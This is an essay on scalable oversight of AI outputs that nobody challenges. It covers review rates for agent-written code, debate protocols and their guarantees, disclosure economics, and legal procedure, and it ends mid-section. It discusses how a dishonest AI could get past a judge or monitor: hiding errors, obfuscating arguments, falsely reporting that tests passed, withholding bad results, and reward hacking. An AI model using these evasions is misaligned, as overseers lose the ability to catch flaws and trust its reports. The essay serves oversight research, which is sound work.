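# Oversight of AI outputs when no adversary is present to challenge them

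## Why most AI outputs meet no opponent

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems whose work is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check directly. Several of its best-known proposals depend on an opponent, a person or AI whose task is to find flaws in an output and argue against it before a judge. The judge is whoever decides whether to accept the output or what reward it earns. Everyday use seldom involves an opponent. Someone asks an AI system for something, may look the result over, and uses it. An unchallenged output is one that people accept or act on before any opponent has contested it.

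Software gives the clearest example because it leaves records. A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that can edit files and run commands, for a new feature. The agent writes the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add a change to a shared codebase. The same developer then edits a few lines and merges it. Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes this routine and reports how common it is. Maliha Noushin Raida and Daqing Hou of the Rochester Institute of Technology classified 25,264 agent-written pull requests from May to July 2025, drawn from public projects with some following. In 78.9% of them, a single developer both reviewed and fixed the code.

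That developer judges a change he asked for and presumably wants, and nobody has the job of arguing against it. Pull requests with a single reviewer were merged about as often (81.2%) as those where several people took part (80.3%). The comparison is loose, since people working alone mostly added features and groups mostly fixed things, and the data don't cover what happened after the merge.

### Debate, consultancy and their relatives in court

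In debate, two AI systems argue against each other before a judge who may be weaker than either of them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can still recognise it when one system points it out in the other's argument. In consultancy, a single AI argues for an answer, and the judge hears only that argument. Researchers compare the two methods because the difference in their results roughly measures what the opponent contributes. A critic is an AI that reviews another AI's answer and reports whether and why it is wrong. A critic can serve as the opponent, but not if it is rewarded for agreeing with the AI it reviews.

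Most AI use is closer to consultancy than to debate. When an agent writes code, for example, it usually also writes the description that the reviewer reads first.

Courts make the same distinctions under older names. In an adversarial procedure, as in English and American trials, opposing parties find and present the evidence. In an inquisitorial procedure, more common in continental Europe, the judge or another official directs the search. In an ex parte proceeding, the decision-maker hears only one side, as when police apply for a search warrant or a creditor asks a court to freeze an account before the debtor can empty it. Judges have made ex parte decisions for centuries, and this report draws on the law for the safeguards they use and the record of how those safeguards fail.

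The analogy is imperfect because a court hears only one side as an exception, which the applicant has to justify, and the missing party is a particular person who will usually find out and can come back to complain. With AI outputs, hearing only one side is the default, and often no particular person is missing. For example, a customer whose data leaks two years from now through a bug merged today doesn't know there was anything to object to.

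### How much work goes unchallenged

Nobody has a count that covers all AI use. The good figures come from software, where checking is also easiest because code can at least be run. Extending them to legal memos or medical summaries would be guesswork, so they are best taken as figures about code.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive sessions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by people who signed up after September 19, 2025. At that time, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default, and users could turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted the agent more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns to around 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets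 this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving every step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but an interruption is much weaker than a challenge. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself sorted by reason, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In other cases, the agent was slow or the user already had enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent on substance in about 3% of turns. The sample also covers only one company's product, used overwhelmingly for software, and omits later review, such as a developer reading the finished code the next morning.

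The default has since changed. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 14, 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans start in a previously optional mode that lets the agent proceed without asking the user, while a classifier screens its actions and stops those that look dangerous. Enterprise customers still had to opt in when Anthropic announced the change, and users who had pinned another setting kept it. OpenAI's Auto-review is a comparable mode.

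Humans seem to be reviewing a smaller share of the work inside companies. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Midway through, the chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI. By the end, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. If the 89% figure also applies to early 2025, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold from then.

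The share with a written human comment fell too, from about 39% to about 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at around half. Most changes therefore went through without written comment from a colleague even before the mandate, and AI made this more common. The problem was the volume of code, not reviewers approving code because AI had written it. Comparing the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that AI-authored pull requests were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that similarly found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code.

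Reverts and quick follow-up fixes stayed flat at the company, which may mean the lost reviews had not been catching much. But people can only revert or fix flaws they notice, and these measures miss slower damage such as security holes and code that nobody can maintain. The firm was also an unusually keen adopter with no cap on AI spending, so it may be a better guide to where other firms are heading than to where they are now.

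Public code shows the opposite trend. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) collected the full pull-request histories of 2,860 public repositories up to February 2026. Among merged agent-written pull requests, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written ones. The two trends are compatible because the median project in Raida and Hou's data received only one or two agent pull requests in three months, a manageable number, whereas the load on each reviewer at the company doubled.

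The 12% figure is less reassuring than it looks because it counts the person who invoked the agent as a reviewer. Averaged across projects over the whole period, 34.5% of agent pull requests had no human review, and in another 40.1% the only human in the thread was that person. About a quarter involved anybody else, compared with nearly half for human-written changes. This report treats the person who invoked the agent as a judge with a stake in approving the change, though Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that one can argue the agent is the real author and that person is an independent reviewer. The sample leaves out private code, projects with no agent-written pull requests, and any review off the platform. Its rules for spotting agents also miss some AI-assisted work.

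Other counts vary with the definition of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 71% of agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, but in 58% of those cases only AI agents had done the reviewing, which leaves about 30% with a recorded human reviewer. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) counts review comments instead, and finds them on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted agent pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, of which 288 showed no back-and-forth and no changes by a reviewer. Some of the reviewers in those 288 cases may have read every line and found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which ones did and which read nothing.

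### Three ways for an opponent to be missing

In the simplest case, nobody asks for an opponent, because one would take too much labor, slow the work down or break secrecy. The company's overloaded reviewers are an example of the first reason. Speed matters because the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, and a debate over each turn would take longer than the work. Secrecy is the classic reason in law, since a suspect who hears about the warrant will hide the evidence. With AI, the concern is more often confidentiality. For example, Anthropic's own researchers could not read the sessions they were counting. Leaving the opponent out can be sensible. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' test changes were merged that way but only 25% of their bug fixes, which suggests that people were saving their attention for what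 seemed risky.

An idle opponent is present but has no reason to object. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agent-written pull requests on GitHub in 2025, made by 400 repeat reviewers. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Inline comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of a reviewer's experience to the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so these reviewers had not simply become lenient. However, the agents may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule that out.

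Anthropic's test of its permission prompts avoids this problem because researchers planted the flaw themselves. Claude Code users had been approving 97% of requests. The researchers inserted a dangerous command into coding sessions by 1,053 paid testers, who caught it 13.6% of the time. Paid testers may care less than people working on their own machines, but the rate is still very low. The test gives a rare direct estimate of detection probability, written *s*, which is the chance that an existing flaw reaches the judge by any route before acceptance. Here *s* was about 0.14, with a human looking at the command and able to refuse it.

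Automated review is an obvious remedy, since an AI reviewer costs little and doesn't tire, but much of its feedback can be unusable. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examines 3,109 pull requests and finds that those with only AI reviewers were merged 45% of the time, against 68% for those with only human reviewers. Of 98 AI-only pull requests that were closed without being merged, 60% had received feedback of which less than about a third was actionable. A judge may miss a valid objection when most of the comments around it aren't actionable.

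A more serious problem is an opponent who shares the author's blind spots. Suppose two reviewers each catch half of all flaws. If their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If they miss exactly the same flaws, the second adds nothing and *s* stays at 50%. The best evidence on how alike AI reviewers are comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for pairs of humans. A human and an AI overlapped 5.1% of the time, so adding a single AI to a human panel brought nearly as much variety as adding another person would. This evidence is indirect, because overlap in what reviewers notice is only a clue to what they all miss, and because the study compared reviewers with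 each other, while oversight depends on whether a reviewer resembles the author. Still, more copies of one AI reviewer probably help less than their number suggests.

### Absence in training and absence in use

All these figures concern the use of AI outputs, where the harm from having no opponent is whatever harm the accepted flaw does. That harm is often limited. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. But a merged bug does damage until somebody finds it, even if the merge is reversible in principle.

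In training, the judge's decision becomes a reward, which makes whatever earned it more likely to recur, including any flaws the judge missed. If the judge keeps missing the same kind of flaw, the model can learn to produce outputs that contain it. This is reward hacking, or judge hacking when the model exploits the judge's own errors. A low *s* lets existing flaws through when the model is in use, and in training it can also increase the number of flaws the model produces.

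The practical obstacles also differ between training and deployment. Cost and speed are weaker excuses for leaving out an opponent during training, because no customer is waiting and the developer can spread the cost over every later use of the model. Shared blind spots are probably a stronger concern there, since the cheapest critic is often a copy or close relative of the model being trained. Having an opponent in one setting also doesn't provide one in the other. For example, a model trained under constant challenge may later be used by a developer who approves everything it produces.

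## What debate theory assumes about the opponent

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions that are too hard for the judge to answer alone. Two AI systems each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which one said the most useful true things. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards each system for winning.

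"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on vacation, with one answering Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would pick it. The first system then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge has then followed only one line of argument out of a huge number. The result is good evidence about the whole question only if both systems chose their best available reply at every turn.

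The debate proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others.

They also meant the opponent mainly for training. They wrote that in use, the debate can stop once the systems have stated their answers. The original proposal therefore produces unchallenged outputs by design, and relies on the trained system staying honest without an opponent. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out four conditions for this to work with an AI research agent that might sabotage work inside an AI company. The agent must be good at debate, being good at debate must imply that it is mostly honest, its honesty must not decline much in deployment, and the deployment must tolerate some errors. Buhl proposes keeping the agent honest by continuing to train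 it during deployment, which presumably means having an opponent challenge at least some of its outputs.

### What the opponent adds

Irving and colleagues support their proposal with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual stand-in for a feasible amount of work. Alone, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single AI gives it a written proof to check, which corresponds to consultancy, it can answer the questions in NP, the class whose "yes" answers have proofs that are quick to check. A completed sudoku, for example, is quick to check even if solving it took a long time.

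With an opponent, the AI has to make an opening statement that wins whatever the opponent replies, and each further round adds another requirement of this kind. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE when both sides debate optimally. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a board game of limited length. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

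Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose an AI states how many primes there are below 2^100. The judge can test one number for primality but not 2^100 of them. So the AI also states the count for each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of those counts must be false. The opponent identifies a false one, the AI splits that half in the same way, and after 100 rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests.

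Without an opponent, either the AI or the judge has to choose which half to examine. A dishonest AI can put the whole error in one half each time, so if the AI chooses, it will lead the judge to a number it reported truthfully. If the judge chooses by tossing a coin, the chance of following the error through all 100 choices is 1 in 2^100. The opponent contributes only 100 bits of advice about where to look, but the judge has no other way to get them in this game.

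### Why one AI and a clever judge are not enough

A different game can settle prime counting without an opponent. Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows that a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins and question a single untrusted AI at length can also decide every problem in PSPACE, with a tiny chance of error. Adding an opponent therefore does not enlarge the class of problems such a judge can decide.

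In the proof, the judge and the AI translate the problem into polynomials over a finite field, which is a number system with finitely many elements. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so an AI that misstates one is wrong almost everywhere. A judge who checks a random point will therefore probably notice the lie, whereas randomness did not help the judge in the halving game.

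But this translation requires knowing how the question is decided. A primality test can be rewritten as arithmetic because its steps are known, but human judgment can't. A lawyer can tell us whether clause 14 or clause 15 of a contract is fair, but can't answer a question about a field element that corresponds to no clause. Complexity theorists model such judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false once computations can consult a black box. The debate result still holds because the debaters never need to look inside the box. They narrow their dispute to a single question, which the judge puts to the oracle.

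Some computations can be overseen without an opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) start from a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single-AI method works for every computation that uses an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the judge has to check them all. Chen and colleagues show that a single AI is enough when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers are wrong.

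In one of their protocols, the AI first commits to all the answers with a cryptographic hash, so that it cannot change them later, and proves that its conclusion follows from them. The judge then checks 2/ε randomly chosen answers, which is 200 checks for ε = 1%, however long the work is. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, the judge finds no wrong answer with a probability of at most about 14%, and repeating the procedure lowers this further. Their other exception is an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial. Human judgment can hardly be put in that form, although a database can.

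Robustness is sensible to want where human judgment is involved, since people make mistakes anyway. However, many tasks aren't robust. One bad line of code in 10,000 can open a security hole, and a judge who reads 200 random lines has a 2% chance of seeing it. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust. Their judge also needs a description of the computation the AI was supposed to carry out, which people often lack for the tasks they most want help with.

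### Stopping at the disputed step

The original theory assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate to remove this assumption. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

The simplest version uses cross-examination, in which the participants can question separate copies of a debater that don't see each other's answers. The AI making the claim writes out every step of its work, and the opponent names one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step, using the few earlier steps it depends on, and rules for the opponent if the step is wrong and for the AI otherwise. For a legal contract, a human would read a small, fixed number of sentences, whatever the contract's length.

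Human judgments vary, so there is also a version of the protocol that uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with an AI reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The AI leaves out one study and estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear methodological flaw in it. The opponent can stop the protocol at this or any other step. If it stops here, human raters look at that study, and the AI wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%. If the opponent never stops the protocol, the judge accepts the AI's final answer.

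The guarantee has two parts. If the claim is true, an AI that follows the rules convinces the judge with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false, the judge accepts it with probability at most 2/5, whatever the AI does, provided that the opponent follows the rules. Repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome widens the gap between these probabilities. The second part does not hold if the opponent is missing or idle, because the judge checks only what the opponent points to. A dishonest AI can then get a false claim accepted every time.

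The opponent must also be able to find the error. An opponent who names a step at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a single error among 10,000 steps. To find it reliably, the opponent has to redo essentially the whole computation, and the judge saves effort only because the opponent does this work.

Unlike the 2018 proposal, this one keeps the opponent during deployment. The two AI systems still run the protocol, but without human feedback, and the user trusts the output unless the opponent objects. This improves on having no opponent, but the user now depends on the opponent to object when something is wrong.

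### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge must inspect. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to decide correctly.

Their main method is again cross-examination. They represent the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each perform one elementary logical operation. The AI writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. In a circuit of a million gates, a name takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can decide every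 problem that efficient debate can decide, and no others.

For an input of a million bits, this comes to around 20 queries. Any question that depends on all million bits needs at least about that many, and harder ones can need more. By the same method, a circuit with a trillion gates would take 43 queries, which is still a very small number of bits to check.

However, nearly all of those bits come from the opponent. In the million-gate example, 20 of the 23 bits are the opponent's message about where to look, and if the opponent identifies no error, the judge sides with the AI. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and leaves realistic limits as an open problem. It shows how little a human needs to read when a good opponent is available, but it doesn't make good opponents easier to obtain.

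### When the opponent cannot find the flaw

Even a capable and willing opponent may fail to expose a flawed argument. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had come up in experiments with debate. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into subclaims so difficult that the opponent can't locate the error, even when both debaters know there is one. If the rules favour a debater whenever the opponent can't point to a specific mistake, the dishonest debater wins.

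Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem by making the AI write out a complete argument that a human could check in full, given enough time. For code, this would mean documentation that explains how and why every piece works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) instead makes the opponent, rather than the AI, the winner when neither side can find a flaw. The opponent assigns each subclaim a probability of being true, and the AI has to pick a probability it says is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

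The opponent is like a code reviewer who can't find a bug but can say which parts look doubtful, which leaves the author to produce tests. The AI's argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. (A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the paper's original definition of stability.) The protocol errs on the side of rejection, so some correct arguments lose. It still depends on an opponent who assigns sensible probabilities, since one who assigns 99% to everything would let obfuscated arguments through.

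*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems, one that holds for each question and not just on average. In the paper's example, an AI claims that most published papers support a statistical assumption, and puts the share at two thirds. If at most half actually support it, the AI has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. An opponent who picks one at random from the supposedly supportive two thirds then has at least a one in four chance of finding a false description, and ten picks raise that minimum to about 94%. If the AI instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single error would reverse the result, and the opponent can win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to errors.

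A human judge could also pick papers at random, without an opponent. Random picking becomes impractical when each subclaim rests on further subclaims. If the judge has a one in four chance of picking the flawed subclaim at each of five levels, only about one search in a thousand reaches the error. An AI opponent can run that many searches and then show the judge the one flawed subclaim it found.

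### What silence tells the judge

These theorems assume that the opponent plays well. A real opponent finds some flaws and misses others, so the judge has to decide how strongly the absence of an objection suggests that there is no flaw.

Let r be the share of outputs that have a flaw, and s the detection probability. Suppose for now that there are no false alarms, and that the judge rejects an output exactly when a flaw comes to light. A share rs of all outputs is then flawed and rejected, which leaves 1 − rs accepted. Of all outputs, r(1 − s) are flawed and accepted anyway. The share of accepted outputs that are flawed is therefore

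r(1 − s) / (1 − rs).

If one output in five is flawed, 1,000 outputs divide up as follows.

| Detection probability s | Flawed and rejected | Accepted | Flawed among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 200 (20%) |
| 0.14 | 28 | 972 | 172 (17.7%) |
| 0.45 | 90 | 910 | 110 (12.1%) |
| 0.70 | 140 | 860 | 60 (7.0%) |

The 0.14 is roughly the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught a planted dangerous command. At that rate, an output accepted after a person checks it is only slightly less likely to be flawed than an unchecked one. Even if an opponent finds 70% of flaws, one in 14 accepted outputs is still flawed. The opponent would have to find about 96% of flaws to reduce that to one in 100.

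False alarms make silence even less informative. If an opponent objects to 45% of flawed outputs and also to 45% of sound ones, its response tells the judge nothing, and 20% of the outputs that draw no objection are flawed, the same share as among all outputs. The opponent's usefulness depends on how much more often it objects to flawed work than to sound work. The formula also treats all flaws alike, whereas a dishonest AI would choose flaws that the opponent tends to miss. It also holds r fixed, which is reasonable for a finished model but not for one still learning from the judge's decisions.

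Perhaps the most practical difficulty is that a judge can't tell from silence alone whether the opponent examined the work. If the judge believes that an opponent who catches 70% of flaws examined it, the judge will put the risk of a flaw at 7%, but if the opponent was absent, the risk is 20%. If the opponent examines a random half of outputs and the judge doesn't know which half, the correct figure is 14%. Courts handle this better, because they normally require proof that a defendant received the papers before treating a failure to reply as grounds for a ruling. An approved pull request with no comments usually carries no comparable proof that the reviewer read the code.

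### Assuming the worst from silence

As well as interpreting an opponent's silence, a judge can draw conclusions from what the AI leaves out, and an argument from economics suggests that doing so could make an opponent unnecessary. Economists call this argument unravelling and credit it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, a salesman has data about a product and can reveal or conceal any of it, but cannot misreport it.

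CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) sets out reasoning about companies that is easy to apply to a coding agent. Suppose the agent has run ten tests and can show the judge the log or withhold it. An agent with ten passes will show it. A missing log then means nine passes at most, so an agent with nine will show its log too, because otherwise the judge will group it with agents that did worse. The same applies at eight passes and so on down, until only an agent with no passes has nothing to gain from showing the log. A judge who treats every missing log as ten failures will therefore see nearly every log.

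Milgrom calls this attitude extreme skepticism. The judge loses nothing by it, since in equilibrium hardly anyone stays silent. But it works only if disclosure is costless and the judge can detect that the speaker is withholding something. The condition that the speaker can't misreport is also harder to meet with AI than with salesmen, because truth-in-advertising laws restrain salesmen. A model can write that all the tests passed when it never ran them, unless the log comes directly from the machine that runs the tests. And for most work, no document proves the absence of flaws. The first step of the argument then fails, because an honest agent with a sound output may have nothing to show.

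Even with honest logs, unravelling fails when the judge can't tell whether the speaker knew anything. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, build on that work to prove that full disclosure is never an equilibrium if the receiver is unsure whether the sender is informed. Senders with bad news stay silent, and the receiver can't distinguish them from senders who have no news.

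The judge learns less from an agent's silence when the agent may not have run a test. Suppose that 20 of 100 outputs are flawed, and that the agent runs a perfectly reliable test on a random half of them without the judge knowing which half. Of the 50 tested outputs, 40 pass and the agent reports those results. It reports nothing about the 10 that fail or the 50 it didn't test, 10 of which are also flawed. The judge therefore has 60 outputs with no reported result, and 20 of them are flawed. The chance that one of these is flawed is 33%, compared with 20% for the full set. If the agent had tested everything, every output without a reported result would be flawed. The judge can stop all 20 flawed outputs by rejecting the 60, but this also discards 40 sound ones. Accepting them lets through all 20 flaws, including the 10 that the agent found.

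Running the tests on the judge's own computer would solve the problem for tests, because the judge would then have the same information as the agent. It's much harder to find out whether a model detected in its reasoning that a legal citation looked doubtful.

The information withheld also tends to be the worst. Hummel and colleagues find that a manager who only wants a high share price will disclose moderately bad news and withhold extremely bad news. The receiver assumes that a silent sender's news is average for senders who might stay silent, so a sender gains by disclosing news better than that average and withholding anything worse. If the judge of the coding agent treats a missing log like one with five passes, the agent will show a log with six passes but withhold one with two.

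## What adversarial and inquisitorial procedures bring to light

A judge who can't rely on speakers to volunteer facts that hurt their case can hear those facts from someone with the opposite interest, as in an adversarial procedure, or look for them, as in an inquisitorial one. Economists have modelled the choice between the two procedures for decades, and psychologists began studying it in experiments with students in the early 1970s. None of this research concerns AI, so any implications for AI are inferences.

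### Ruling against the party who should have known

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) shows that the adversarial procedure is strictly better than the inquisitorial one, even assuming that an arbitrator who investigates is, on average, as well informed as the two parties. The result therefore does not depend on the parties knowing more about their own affairs than an outsider does.

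A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and that evidence is conclusive and impossible to forge, although a party can withhold it. An arbitrator who investigates finds the answer half the time and otherwise guesses, so he is right 75% of the time. Suppose instead that he listens to a claimant who knows the answer 80% of the time and a respondent who knows it 20% of the time, an average of the same 50%. If neither produces evidence, the arbitrator reasons that the claimant would probably have had proof of a true claim, and rules against the claimant. He then decides every false claim and 80% of true claims correctly, so he is right 90% of the time.

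Shin attributes the advantage to increasing returns. Each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information. In the example, the better informed the claimant is, the more the arbitrator can infer from his silence.

The respondent contributes nothing here, because the arbitrator would have rejected the claim anyway whenever the respondent could prove it false. The whole gain comes from putting the burden of proof on the better-informed party, which for an AI output is usually the AI. Like the unravelling argument, this works only if nobody can forge the evidence and the judge draws the right conclusion from silence.

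People don't seem to reason as Shin supposes when the decisive fact never comes out. Block and Parker (2000) studied laboratory disputes of this kind in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making in the Absence of Successful Fact Finding*. Their judges did not follow Shin's reasoning, and those in the adversarial version were more inclined to split the money equally. The published version, *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (2004), reports that the inquisitorial judges were more accurate in these disputes, the opposite of Shin's prediction. An AI judge might follow the reasoning better than people do, but a developer would have to test that before relying on it.

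### Why one investigator won't look for both sides

Shin takes the parties' knowledge as given, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, ask who will gather the information. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate their model in a simple form. A decision-maker can choose A, B or the status quo. There may be a good argument for A and, independently, a good argument for B. If only one argument is found, she should choose the option it supports. Otherwise, she should keep the status quo. She can't verify the effort put into searching or write a contract on the quality of the evidence, so she can only make pay depend on the decision.

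Suppose each search takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time. An investigator who makes one search has a 50% chance of changing the decision. If he makes both, his chance of finding exactly one argument is still 50%, and finding two changes nothing because they cancel out. The second search takes more effort without making a changed decision more likely, so he won't make both for any payment tied to the decision.

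The decision-maker can solve the problem by hiring two rival advocates and paying each one 4 if the decision goes that advocate's way and nothing otherwise. An advocate who searches wins when he finds his argument and his rival doesn't. This happens 25% of the time, so his expected pay of 1 just covers his effort.

An AI system trained to get its answers accepted is rewarded according to the judge's decision. It therefore has no incentive to look for flaws in an answer the judge would otherwise accept, even if it is asked to list the drawbacks. A separate system rewarded for successful objections does have that incentive. However, this argument for a separate system assumes that the judge can't reward the evidence itself. If a flaw is easy to confirm, as when a test fails, a developer could reward a single system for every real flaw it reports. The case for two advocates is strongest where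 the judge can decide whether to accept an answer but can't grade how well a system searched for flaws.

Beniers and colleagues show that a decision-maker can save money by having two advocates search one after the other and setting the second one's pay according to what the first one found. When both search at the same time, one may learn that the other has already found something. He can then hope for the status quo at best, so he will continue only if the decision-maker pays him for that outcome too, and she will sometimes pay for it when he did nothing. Searching in sequence takes longer. AI review already works in this order, since a critic usually sees a finished answer, so a developer could offer the critic more for overturning an answer that looks convincing.

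Partisans who search hard also have more reason to hide what they find. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model a single adviser who shares the decision-maker's goals but starts with a different opinion about the facts. When their opinions are further apart, the adviser puts more effort into gathering information but reveals less of it.

The two procedures also differ in who funds the search for evidence. *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting* (Demougin and Deffains, 2008) finds that the adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But the parties' wealth limits what they spend, so the procedure may produce the wrong level of justice, and inequalities can be large. Under the inquisitorial procedure, the state can set the budget. Here AI developers have an advantage over courts, because they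 can give an opponent as much computing power as the system it opposes.

### Correcting for selection and exaggeration

Partisans present the evidence that most favours them rather than a fair sample. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) treat this as a statistical problem in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*. Their adversarial judge compares the most favourable evidence from each side, while their inquisitorial judge averages a neutral sample. The parties have better information, but the investigator has no stake in the outcome, and neither procedure is always better.

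Extremes are sometimes more useful than averages. If ten measurements are spread evenly between two fixed limits, the midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates the centre better than the average does. If they follow a bell curve, the average is better, because one outlier can move the midpoint a long way. For AI outputs, the choice depends largely on the question. An average is reasonable for judging the quality of an essay, but one serious security hole makes code unsafe however good the rest is, and averaging would hide it.

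In *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, Emons and Fluet (2009) allow the parties to lie. The plaintiff and defendant know the true damages, while the judge knows only how damages are usually distributed. Testifying has a fixed cost, and exaggerating adds a cost proportional to the square of the exaggeration. In equilibrium, at most one party testifies.

For example, suppose that damages average 10 and the fixed cost of testifying is 2. If the true figure is 11, the plaintiff would gain only 1 by proving it, so neither party testifies and the judge awards 10. If the true figure is 15, only the plaintiff testifies, claiming about 15.98. The judge expects this much exaggeration and awards 15. If the true figure is 5, only the defendant testifies.

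A judge can therefore learn the truth from one exaggerating witness, but there are two problems with applying this result to unchallenged AI outputs. First, the silent party in the courtroom model knows the truth and could have spoken, so the judge can learn something from his silence that she couldn't learn if there were no opposing party. More importantly, the judge can undo the exaggeration only because bigger lies cost more, as when an expert witness charges extra for stretching the truth further. Without that extra cost, every plaintiff would make the same enormous claim and the judge would learn nothing from it. A language model can write that 500 tests passed as easily as that 480 did.

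In the inquisitorial version of the model in Emons and Fluet's *Accuracy versus Falsification Costs*, the judge decides whom to hear. The paper finds that each party distorts the evidence less when both testify than when one testifies alone. Control over testimony is most useful to a judge who cares either very little or very much about errors. A judge who cares very little hears nobody, which spares everyone the expense. A judge who cares very much orders testimony and learns the truth even when the parties would have said nothing if given the choice. An AI opponent that had to pay for each objection would likewise stay silent about small flaws, so a judge might prefer to order a full review of the most important outputs.

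### What law students passed on to the judge

The most useful experiment on what partisans and neutrals report is Lind, Thibaut and Walker's *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (1973). In it, 104 first-year law students acted as attorneys in a stabbing case. Adams had stabbed his friend Zemp with a piece of glass after Zemp knocked him to the floor of a tavern and threw something at him, and the only issue was whether Adams had acted in self-defence. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and had five chances to buy facts, at a price that rose with every purchase, then chose which ones to pass on to the judge. Eight law students had rated beforehand how far each fact favoured either man.

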